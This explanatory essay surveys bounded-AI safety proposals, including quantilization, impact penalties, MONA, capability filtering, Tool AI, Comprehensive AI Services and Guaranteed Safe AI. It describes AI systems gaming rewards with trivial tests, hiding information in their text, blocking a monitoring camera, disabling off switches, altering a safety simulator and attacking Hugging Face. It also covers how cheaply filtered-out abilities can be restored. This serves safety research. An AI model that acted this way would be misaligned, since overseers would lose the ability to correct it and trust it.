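One reader suggested feeding the model's outputs back into its training, so that its standard for good research would gradually improve. But if each round selects the top 1%, three rounds can make a rare disaster a million times as likely. The essay's author also worried that a series of small improvements could lead from an ordinary human to a very dangerous model. Another reader replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other optimisers when the baseline is safe and the task needs little filtering, not to make such models safer.

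### Do these limits work on language models?

Best-of-n sampling, which developers already use, is closely related to quantilization. A language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This makes any given answer at most n times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one, so n limits the strength of optimisation.

In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then chose whichever of n outputs a smaller model scored highest. As n increased, the large model's score for the chosen output first rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. A penalty for moving away from the original language model worked much like stopping training early, and did not improve the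 large model's score at a given distance from the original.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, proves that this rise and fall is unavoidable for a broad class of such selection methods. The paper also introduces a procedure for finding the setting where the true reward peaks, and reports better results with it on mathematics, reasoning and human preferences. The procedure needs true rewards for a sample of answers, so developers still locate the turning point by measuring it, which is compatible with Maier and colleagues' argument.

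The true reward for a maths problem is easy to check, and a wrong answer does little damage. These experiments show that limited selection can improve the quality of answers, but they don't test whether it would prevent an agent from taking a rare, irreversible action.

### Penalising side effects

Designers can also try to limit what an agent does to its surroundings. An impact penalty gives the agent the score

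task reward − weight × impact

where the weight determines how cautious the agent is. The hard part is defining impact so that the agent can clean a room but not break the furniture.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one definition of side effects in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They compare how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world with how easily it could have reached that state if it had done nothing, and penalise the average loss. If a robot breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact, so the penalty is large. The penalty for moving a chair is small, because the robot can move it back.

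The comparison can create bad incentives. In one of the researchers' small grid worlds, sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has reason to stop the person eating, because the sushi was there at the start. In another, a vase will fall off the belt and break unless the agent rescues it. An agent that compares the outcome with a world in which it never acted may rescue the vase, collect its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to cancel its impact. They avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

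Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The method penalises an agent for any change in how well it could achieve a set of extra goals, whether for better or worse. These goals can be random, because actions such as breaking things or gaining power usually affect many goals at once.

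This can discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. Suppose it could achieve an average of 0.7 on the extra goals after disabling the switch, but 0 if it did nothing and somebody shut it down. With a weight of 2, disabling the switch loses the agent 1.4 points, which is more than the task reward of 1. A penalty on lost options alone would not discourage this, because escaping shutdown gives the agent more options.

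In the 2019 paper's grid worlds, agents with this penalty avoided side effects, including disabling the off switch. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later tested the method in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), they reported that with just one random extra goal, agents completed their tasks and avoided many side effects, with only a modest loss of performance.

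Those worlds are still much simpler than an office or a computer network. The penalty is also a proxy that a capable agent could exploit. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent might build a second machine to do its work while keeping its own abilities almost unchanged. The measured impact would then be low, even though the penalty would not restrain the second machine.

Useful work also has large effects. A cure for cancer would change hospitals, pensions and millions of lives, so an impact penalty weighted heavily enough to prevent every large change would also prevent the cure. Such a penalty therefore suits a cleaning robot better than a system meant to transform medicine, unless the designers can separate intended changes from unintended ones.

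### Rewarding one step at a time

Many of the plans that worry researchers take several steps, with early actions that bring a benefit only later. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove the incentive for such plans in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards. MONA rewards each step based only on its immediate result and an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be. The overseer can look ahead, but training never reinforces a step because of what it eventually led to.

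In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if its code passed. Suppose thorough tests give it a 60% chance of passing and trivial tests 100%. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests. If the overseer rates the thorough tests at 0.9 and the trivial ones at 0.2, MONA favours the thorough ones, because the reward for passing no longer counts towards the first step, writing the tests.

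Under ordinary training, the model learned to write overly easy tests, and its code became worse as its measured reward rose. MONA prevented this. It also worked in a second experiment, where ordinary training taught a model to hide information in its text for later use, and in a grid world where an agent could block a camera that was monitoring it. In each case the overseer didn't have to detect the trick, because MONA gave the model no reward for setting it up.

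MONA does not prevent cheating that is rewarded within a single step. The incentive to cheat over several steps also returns if overseers base their approval on which actions led to high rewards in the past. The method can also reduce performance when a good action looks bad to the overseer. A chess program trained this way might never learn to sacrifice its queen if the overseer couldn't see why the sacrifice would win.

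An agent with a short horizon has less reason to resist shutdown, because the benefits of staying on mostly come later. The essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* is pessimistic about most safety proposals, but exempts short-horizon agents and agents that stay very close to imitating people. Its argument concerns advanced agents that plan over the long term towards a goal in an unfamiliar environment, and it allows that other agents could be dangerous for other reasons. An agent trained with MONA can still take part in a long and harmful plan if the overseer approves each step, so the protection depends on the overseer recognising dangerous steps.

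## Can an AI system's abilities be confined to one domain?

Quantilizers, impact penalties and short horizons limit what a system does with its abilities. Bagiński and Shovelain also want to limit which abilities it has. Their Goldilocks zone conjecture is true only if developers can make a system excellent at some skills while keeping it poor at others.

### A drug-discovery assistant

The laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs is a good test, because Bagiński and Shovelain list what it must and must not be able to do. Its domain is medical and biochemical research, from searching the literature and the internet to running laboratory tests of promising compounds.

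They worry mainly that the assistant could start a reaction that damages equipment or produce a drug with disastrous consequences. Goodhart's law makes a bad drug more likely, since a search that optimises hard for good test results may find compounds that pass the tests for the wrong reasons. Outside approval of each experiment guards against dangerous reactions, and the long animal and human trials guard mainly against harmful drugs. Those running the trials would have to consider harms that appear only after years, or only in patients unlike those in the trial.

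The assistant must not be good at persuading people or at copying itself to other machines. Some overlaps between these forbidden abilities and the required ones are easy to find, though Bagiński and Shovelain don't compare them one by one.

| Required ability | Overlap with a dangerous ability |
|---|---|
| Understanding the relevant literature | Research on psychiatric drugs, addiction and placebos describes what influences people |
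| Browsing the web and using research tools | A system that copies itself elsewhere also has to operate unfamiliar websites and software |
| Turning findings into a chemical search | A model that predicts toxicity so as to avoid it can also search for toxic compounds |
| Designing experiments and correcting faults | Repairing an automated experiment may mean rewriting code, and a good proposal has to convince a reviewer |

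Most of these overlaps are partial. A chemist can be good with a web browser without knowing how to break into a server. But knowledge of toxicity can't be on the forbidden list, because a drug designer needs it. Bagiński and Shovelain call a domain "high-risk" if the abilities that bring great benefits there are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage, and they give medical research as an example. The forbidden list helps keep the assistant from acting outside the laboratory, but inside it people depend mostly on the safety measures.

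Another of their examples is a software engineering agent that must be able to write and test programs but unable to insert deliberate vulnerabilities. Here the required and prohibited abilities overlap even more, because anyone who knows how to fix a vulnerability also knows how to leave one in the code.

### Evidence from early 2025

Bagiński and Shovelain had three reasons to think lopsided systems were feasible. One was that the models of early 2025 had surprising gaps. OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play perfect noughts and crosses, even when the prompt explained how. Models in the o1 line also did worse than the older GPT-4o on some language tasks, which suggested that a model of a given size gains some skills at the expense of others.

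Gaps in a model's abilities are a weak basis for a safety case. General models have made large gains in mathematics, software and long tasks, and developers have a commercial reason to fix weaknesses that frustrate customers. A model can also be dangerous in a domain where it is relatively weak, if its absolute ability there is high enough. For example, if a model keeps improving at both chemistry and persuasion, it may eventually be able to persuade its supervisors to do what it wants, even if it is still better at chemistry.

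They also observed that language models had changed the economy very little in the two years after GPT-4, because fitting a model into an existing business took a lot of tedious work. They took this as a sign that general knowledge doesn't automatically bring mastery of every domain, but warned that models might soon do that work themselves. This has begun to happen in software, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 found their own way through systems that nobody had prepared for them. Fitting a model into a laboratory full of instruments may remain harder. But difficult integration holds back useful work as much as dangerous work, so it can't make a system good at only one of them.

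AlphaFold has held up better as evidence that an AI system's abilities can be confined to one domain. It learned from data about proteins, and it predicts their structures instead of producing plans or arguments, so it has no obvious way to persuade anyone or copy itself. It shows that a system can outdo the best human experts and still be narrow. But it answers one kind of question, and scientists decide what to ask and what to do with the answers. An assistant that reads papers, uses the web and runs experiments is much harder to confine.

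### Do abilities rise together?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a common factor called *g*, a single number for each person that explains as much of the variation across all the scores as possible. Bagiński and Shovelain list *g* among their open questions. If AI systems have something similar, a model might not be able to become brilliant at chemistry without becoming good at everything else.

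Researchers have looked for such a factor in language models, using benchmark scores in place of human test scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with 40–60% in typical human studies. If the five scores were uncorrelated, it would account for roughly 20%.

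Studies with more models give lower but still high figures. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that one factor accounted for about 66% across 12 tests.

Some analyses find more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) identifies three, corresponding to comprehension, reasoning and predicting text, but they are related, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an attempt to sort the tests on a public leaderboard into separate abilities. The researchers could not get an acceptable fit, and ended up with one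 factor that influenced every test and another for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

Part of the common factor reflects progress, because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the time trend, his figure fell from 90% to 77%. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor also weakened from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when models that reason step by step arrived. But the later group had only four models, so this is at most a hint that abilities are becoming less correlated.

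Suppose a required ability and a forbidden one have a correlation of 0.82, the average between Krakauer's benchmarks, and that scores follow bell curves. A model that only just makes the top 2% or so for the required ability would have about a one-in-500 chance of being average or worse at the forbidden one. With the time trend removed, the correlation is 0.71 and the chance is about one in 45. Both chances are smaller for models that score higher on the required ability. Developers are therefore unlikely to end up in the zone by accident.

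AI models' scores on different tasks tend to rise together, but this is little evidence about whether developers could deliberately confine a system's abilities to one domain. Krakauer distinguishes two readings of the common factor in these scores. On the statistical reading, scores rise together because companies train their models on similar data and try to improve them at everything at once. Similarly, pupils at well-funded schools may do better at both mathematics and music, but closing a school's orchestra won't make them worse at mathematics. If this reading is right, developers can leave out some abilities with little effect on the others. On the mechanistic reading, the models share some machinery that makes them better at all tasks, so trying to leave out one ability will either fail or damage the rest.

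After removing the common factor, Krakauer found a broad division between difficult reasoning and routine execution that persisted across two periods, which he takes to be mechanistic, but the finer groupings changed as companies built different kinds of models. His core benchmarks also include no test of persuasion or self-copying, so we don't know how closely the abilities that matter most here are correlated. Bagiński and Shovelain point out that dyslexia and dyscalculia impair one skill in people without reducing general intelligence, and wonder whether an AI could be similar. Testing this would require withholding an ability from a model and seeing what else it loses.

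### Training on one subject

Training a system only on its own subject is the simplest way to try to make it narrow, but it does not always work. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a case where it failed. They trained small neural networks to tell whether a set of binary digits had an odd or even number of ones. The hard version of the task used 16 digits and combined four easy versions with four digits each. Of 40 networks trained on both the easy and hard versions, 27 learned the hard one, while none of the 40 trained only on the hard one had learned it after two billion examples.

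If drug design depends in the same way on simpler skills that a model picks up from general text, a developer may have to train a broad model first and narrow it later. Michaud and colleagues stress that their task is contrived and that narrow training often works. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a large collection of text.

They also tried to narrow networks that had already learned several skills, by deleting the neurons that mattered least to the skill they wanted to keep. The skills often shared neurons. After the researchers deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training often brought back part of the unwanted one. Another round of training, which concentrated the wanted skill in fewer neurons, solved this problem in their small networks.

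### Removing knowledge or leaving it out

Researchers call removing an ability from a trained language model "unlearning", and so far its effects don't last. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it in its main training, and that a few steps of further training can undo the effects of current methods.

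In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept knowledge of biological weapons out of language models from the start by filtering related documents out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a second model reread the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

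The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of this knowledge that prevented them from comparing the answer options. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training.

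One of those later safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal processing. The safeguard quickly wore off when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the same training did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge. Developers of a bounded system will probably want to update it, so they need a limit that survives harmless updates as well as attacks.

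Resistance for 10,000 steps is less impressive than it sounds. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that such an attack would take about ten hours on one H200, a high-end AI chip, and cost around $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

Rathi and Radford's experiment is closer to what the developer of a bounded scientific system would need, because they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the neighbouring field of biology. They filtered individual tokens, so a biology article could stay in the training data without its medical passages. On medical text, their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much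 less effective, with the resulting model matching an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Filtering was more effective in larger models.

This is good evidence that developers can separate neighbouring subjects. But a classifier can recognise medicine by its vocabulary, whereas persuasion runs through novels, advertisements and everyday arguments, and none of these experiments tried to remove it. Bagiński and Shovelain suggest that a model for drug research needn't learn about politics or society. Training a model only on scientific papers would expose it to less persuasion, but it might also make the model worse at science, if the effect that Michaud and colleagues found in their small networks applies to language.

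### Models that never learn language

Scientific models that don't use human language avoid the difficulty with persuasion. Some of their developers also leave data out of training to prevent misuse. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) explains that the developers of the genetic model Evo 2 excluded data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

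Maiwald and colleagues tested this kind of safeguard on protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some models on all available proteins and others without viral ones. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations, and the researchers scored them by the correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements.

| | Unfiltered: gain from smallest to largest model | Filtered: gain from smallest to largest model |
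|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other proteins | +0.232 | +0.231 |

Making the filtered models larger brought the full benefit on permitted proteins but only about a third of it on viral ones. The two abilities therefore don't have to improve together, which counts against the strongest version of the mechanistic reading, at least for protein models.

But the average hides large differences between viruses. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the average could believe a model performed poorly on all viruses when it was still nearly as good as before on a dangerous one.

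Further training on the missing proteins also reversed the loss, restoring the largest model's performance for less than $80. Even training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter allows, brought the filtered model 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's starting score on viral ones. This matters for whether the zone is stable, because a system can move towards a forbidden ability while learning permitted ones.

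How serious this is depends on who has the model. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and most specialised biological models are open-weight. A company that keeps a model on its own servers faces risks from theft, its own staff and its own later training. Recovery took more resources in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. They trained only one model for each size and filter, all with the same design, so they can't be sure the trend will continue.

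### What tools can add

A model that lacks some knowledge may still be able to look it up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, each easy for a non-expert to answer after reading the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the summary.

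The drug-discovery assistant has to search the literature, so it could find much of what its developers left out of its training. They could restrict it to an approved library. For models on a company's own servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related measure, giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge. They also note that a person with a search tool could find the information without the model's help, so the model might add little to the danger. That is a fair point about malicious users, but it doesn't help developers who want to keep the AI system itself ignorant, for example of how its own security works.

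An assistant that found a textbook on hacking might still lack the skill to use it well, but it could get help from other AI systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries on a message board, and a chemistry model with access to such a board could get code from a model that programs better.

For these reasons, Bagiński and Shovelain judge a system by the abilities of all its parts together. They add that restrictions such as monitoring work only if the model is too weak to get around them, so developers can't rely on external controls alone. A model good enough at computer engineering to defeat its monitor would also regain any abilities the monitor was supposed to suppress.

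### Are some fields dangerous in themselves?

A system confined to biology could still do enormous harm, because biology includes the knowledge needed to make a pandemic virus. Developers can instead draw the boundary inside the field, as Evo 2's did. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a family of viruses to model it well, and did not readily learn to do this from other families. Controlling access to data on the most dangerous viruses might therefore limit what future models can do with those viruses, without making the models much worse at the rest of biology.

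That works for research that doesn't involve those viruses. Designing vaccines against them requires an understanding of how they infect people and evade immunity, and so does designing a weapon. For this work, protection depends on controlling who uses the system and checking what it produces. A secure laboratory can do both, but the developer of an open-weight model can't.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the problem extends to deep scientific understanding in general. In his view, researchers worry too much about whether superintelligence will escape human control, when the fundamental danger is the power it gives whoever uses it. Quantum mechanics made modern electronics possible but also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and people couldn't have had the benefits without the dangers. Future science may contain a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make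 and could kill most of humanity. Bostrom calls this possibility the vulnerable world hypothesis. If it is true, an AI system that speeds up science could help people find such a recipe sooner, even if it always obeyed them and they could switch it off.

Few people would want to use one, but Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. It recruited people with scientific training and made the nerve gas sarin. According to a historian he quotes, the police found enough to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, and Nielsen fears that AI could make groups like this much more competent.

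His argument exposes a gap in the conjecture. Bagiński and Shovelain define the zone's upper edge by the risk from unbounded, non-interruptible optimisation. A system could be well below that edge and still tell someone how to make a catastrophic weapon.

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies respond to dangers as they appear. Governments could control the equipment for making viruses, have suppliers check orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and use the police and intelligence agencies. He expects this to work in the short term but doubts that institutions will keep up if AI abilities increase suddenly. He also acknowledges that nobody yet knows a recipe for ruin, and that the case for concern rests partly on simple models and informal arguments. In a June 2025 postscript, he denied dismissing the danger of losing control. He objects that people treat controlling a superintelligence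 as if it were the same as being safe from it.

Defenders of bounded AI can also answer that Nielsen is discussing systems that outperform people at almost every mental task and can act in the physical world. A protein model is much less useful to a cult than a general assistant that can choose a virus, explain the laboratory work and help fix each mistake. Confining a system to one domain therefore offers some protection against misuse as well as loss of control.

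This answer is weakest where a system would be most valuable. A system that is better at explaining disease can also reveal more about how to cause it. Developers would therefore have to lower the zone's upper edge to allow for what people could do with the results, which might leave plenty of room for a system that designs batteries but very little for one that designs viruses.

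## What bounded systems have been proposed?

One way to bound an AI system is to confine its abilities to one domain. Other designs would let a system know about almost anything and limit something else, such as whether it acts, how long it works or how it reasons. Bagiński and Shovelain regard several of these designs as special cases or close relatives of Bounded AI.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed one of the simplest limits in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, for assuming that any very capable AI would be an agent. In a passage that another writer reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he pointed out that most software is not an agent. Google Maps, for example, considers possible routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best.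 A user who doesn't like the route can change the settings and look at another.

A Tool AI would do the same for much harder problems. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given their data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool describes it to the user, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson, for instance, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its best candidates with their scores.

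The tool design limits what an AI can do, but not what it knows or how it reasons. A person sees each plan before anyone acts on it. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds two ways to do so: killing everyone and curing all diseases. A tool would display both plans, and the user could reject the first.

Karnofsky also said that a tool that needed more data would treat its existing data as fixed and explain what else people should collect. They could later let it collect some data by itself, and would stop reviewing each step only after it had proved reliable. But every review they remove makes the tool a little more like an agent, and Shimi's argument about speed suggests that companies would be under pressure to remove them.

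Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had argued that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn and how to think. Karnofsky found this vague, since ordinary software already searches for good answers without trying to change anything. In a reply to Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a member of the institute's staff conceded that the institute had not addressed the tool argument clearly in writing.

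Another difficulty is that displaying a plan is itself an action. One reader of Karnofsky's text asked what a tool should predict. It could predict what will happen if people carry out the plan, or what will happen if the computer displays it. In the second case, the tool might choose its words for their effect on the user.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that designers can avoid this by rewarding advice according to the results it would have if the client followed it. Suppose a system recommends an operation that is worth 10 points if the patient has it. An honest description persuades half of patients, and an exaggerated one persuades 90%.

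| | Honest description | Exaggerated description |
|---|---|---|
| Score based on what actually happens | 5 | 9 |
| Score assuming the patient has the operation | 10 | 10 |

The second way of scoring removes the reward for exaggeration but doesn't reward honesty, so designers would have to check accuracy separately. Drexler also warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

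Even if a tool is honest, people still have to judge its plans. A plan to kill everyone is easy to reject, but it is much harder to judge a plan that consists of a new molecule and a prediction that it will cure a disease. Review protects people only if they can test the important consequences for themselves, as they can in a drug trial.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to limit the task each AI system performs. He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each of which delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". He called the full collection Comprehensive AI Services. Together, the services could do anything a general AI could do, because some of their work would be to develop new services, but no single system would need all of those abilities.

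Suppose a hospital wants software that plans its operating schedule. A development service would choose suitable components, training data and a measure of performance, then train and test a system with guidance from the hospital. The finished system would produce a schedule within a set time and stop. If it made mistakes, the developers would collect them, train a better version and release it. The version in use wouldn't learn from its own actions.

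This separation of learning from use is important to Drexler. Developers already train systems in one place and run fixed copies elsewhere, so an intelligent machine need not gather experience and ambitions as it works, the way a person does. A translation system can draw on vast knowledge of the world and still do nothing except translate text. Acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown would not improve the translation, so instrumental convergence gives it no reason to do either.

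Drexler adds that strong optimisation can make a system safer. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't make it faster. Similarly, if developers penalise the use of computing power and unwanted side effects, optimising a system for one task should remove abilities that the task doesn't need. He writes that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle.

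That prediction has not held up well. Companies now sell general language models that translate, write software and plan, partly because customers can use one model for many jobs. Drexler's argument still holds for a developer who penalises unneeded abilities, and Michaud and colleagues narrowed small networks in a similar way. But commercial development doesn't automatically lead developers to apply such a penalty.

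His other controls depend less on narrow models. They work at the boundaries between components and don't require anyone to understand what happens inside. A component can't pass on information it never received, and a system without lasting memory can't build up a plan from one job to the next. Developers can also monitor which services a system calls on. A system that organises food production would normally use cooking and delivery services, but a request for help with making nerve poisons should raise an alarm.

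Bagiński and Shovelain describe an eccentric version of this idea called "Sumerian containment". Developers would train a scientific AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian. A second, less capable AI would translate its output into English, but only if the output was about medical research. The scientific AI would have to trick the translator before it could trick a person, and if it escaped, it would leave suspicious traces of Sumerian on the internet. They don't take the proposal entirely seriously, but it shows how a boundary can make manipulation harder without removing scientific ability. A clever system might still hide a message in an ordinary-looking medical report.

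### Cognitive emulations

Conjecture, the company that published Shimi's essay, proposed limiting how a system reasons. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes its plan to build "predictably boundable systems", which the company believes is far simpler than building an aligned general AI directly. A cognitive emulation should be good at chess for the same reasons people are. It would consider a few promising moves, for reasons a player could follow, whereas a conventional chess program examines an enormous number of positions.

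People know a lot about the limits of human reasoning. If a machine reasoned the same way, they could use that knowledge to judge what it might do. They could not do this with an opaque system whose abilities have no known limits.

Conjecture proposes training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly as components of a larger program. Developers would use that program to automate real workflows, then build on the results to handle harder ones. In an insurance office, for example, a language model might extract the date and amount from a claim, ordinary code would check them against the policy, and another model would draft a reply. If the office paid a false claim, an engineer could find the step that went wrong. Conjecture contrasts this approach with what it sees as the default path, in which a company trains one very capable model as a "brain", makes it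 as general as possible and then turns it into an agent.

Outsiders have had little of Conjecture's proposal to test. The company said in 2023 that it would share few technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful and general AI they could. It followed the proposal with a roadmap for "cognitive software" in December 2024.

Human-like reasoning isn't necessarily bounded in its effects, since people lie, manipulate each other and plan wars. An emulation that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person would get through a year of thinking in less than nine hours, and its operator could run thousands of copies. A supervisor who couldn't keep up would get little help from the reasoning being familiar. A defender can reply that the operator chooses the speed and the number of copies, and that a system made of separate steps is easier to slow down and inspect. The proposal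 therefore needs limits on speed and scale as well as on reasoning style. It also has to deal with the language models among its components, which remain hard to understand.

Another objection came from a reader of *Cognitive Emulation*, who complained that the work was disconnected from other safety research and so would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Someone else replied that researchers mostly don't know how to solve alignment, so a very different approach is worth trying.

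### Guaranteed Safe AI

Tool AI relies on people to judge plans. Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of designs that David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others set out in 2024, replaces some of that judgement with mathematical proof. It needs three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

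Bagiński and Shovelain describe a robot surgeon that would work in a similar way. The AI proposes a movement, and a simulation of the patient's body predicts its effect. The system carries out the movement only if the predicted effect complies with a rule, for example that it must not damage an organ without the surgeon's approval. The system tests the most important assumptions carefully on the real patient, and it hands over to the human surgeon when it is very uncertain and a mistake could do great harm. Bagiński and Shovelain add that the AI must not understand the simulation well enough to break it.

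The world model has to represent both uncertainty that designers can express as probabilities on their competing theories and uncertainty that they can't, known as Knightian uncertainty. In the second case, they may want a plan to be safe under every theory they take seriously. Suppose one theory gives a plan a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster and another gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance. If designers are 99% confident in the first theory, the average risk is about one in 100,000. With a limit of one in 10,000, the plan would pass on the average risk but fail under the second theory.

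Both calculations leave out theories that nobody has thought of. In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent maintaining an energy grid altered the safety simulator. A proof about power lines and sensors would miss this if the world model didn't allow the agent to alter the simulator. A proof can establish that a conclusion follows from a model, but not that the model matches the world, and nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how people respond to persuasion.

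Supporters can reply that engineers already certify aircraft and bridges with imperfect models. Engineers can start with machines whose physics they understand well, compare the model's predictions with measurements, and switch to a simple backup controller when the two diverge. The approach is therefore most convincing for such machines.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, backed the approach with £59 million. Dalrymple designed its Safeguarded AI programme, launched in 2024, to produce a "gatekeeper" that would let another AI's plan go ahead only with evidence that the plan met a specification. The programme divided the work into the mathematics and software for writing models and checking proofs, the machine learning to produce those models and proofs, and applications such as electricity grids.

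Dalrymple's own plan, the Open Agency Architecture, is more ambitious. AI systems close to general intelligence would help people build a detailed simulation of the world, and an AI could then carry out only the plans that passed tests inside it. Because these systems might introduce errors, deliberately or not, the plan requires them to write the simulation in a language that people designed, so that automatic tools can check it. Such checks can find contradictions, but they may miss a false statement about the world that is consistent with the rest of the simulation.

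A more modest use is to prove something about the software around an AI, for instance that an operator can always shut it down. *Engineering the future*, a chapter from a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, notes that such proofs are already possible for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes AI will make much longer ones practical.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads work on Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. He and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would propose theories to explain the data it has received. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities to show users how uncertain its answers are.

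An ordinary language model learns to produce the kind of text people write. A Scientist AI would treat a written claim as an event to explain. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to a drug being safe, and is then given the manufacturer's statement that the drug is safe. If manufacturers say this about 95% of safe drugs and 80% of unsafe ones, the probability rises only to 54%. If the statement came from an independent laboratory that says this about 95% of safe drugs but only 10% of unsafe ones, the probability would rise to 90%.

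Researchers could use such a system to develop and test hypotheses. They could also use it to supervise agents, by having it estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and blocking the action if the probability is above some limit. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that develops this design.

Training a large network to predict the world could still produce something with goals. Bengio and his colleagues answer that this training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data and the system's starting assumptions, and that more computing power should bring the system closer to it, whereas with an ordinary reward more power gives an agent more ways to exploit the reward. Their argument describes the end point of ideal training, which a real network will not reach, and nobody can be sure in advance which mistakes the network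 will still make. A supervisor that estimates harm also needs a definition of harm, and an agent that optimises hard against those estimates could look for actions that the supervisor wrongly rates as safe.

### Limiting combinations of properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes prohibiting AI systems that match or exceed the most capable people in all three of autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a broad range of tasks) and intelligence (performing cognitive tasks well). He argues that this combination could replace people wholesale.

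Aguirre worries least about systems such as an auction-bidding program, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, which plays Go at a superhuman level but does nothing else. He thinks systems with two of these properties need much more care, but he would still allow many of them, including a passive "oracle" that answers questions on every subject. He calls these systems tools but doesn't consider them all harmless, and he compares the difference between a tool and a prohibited system to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

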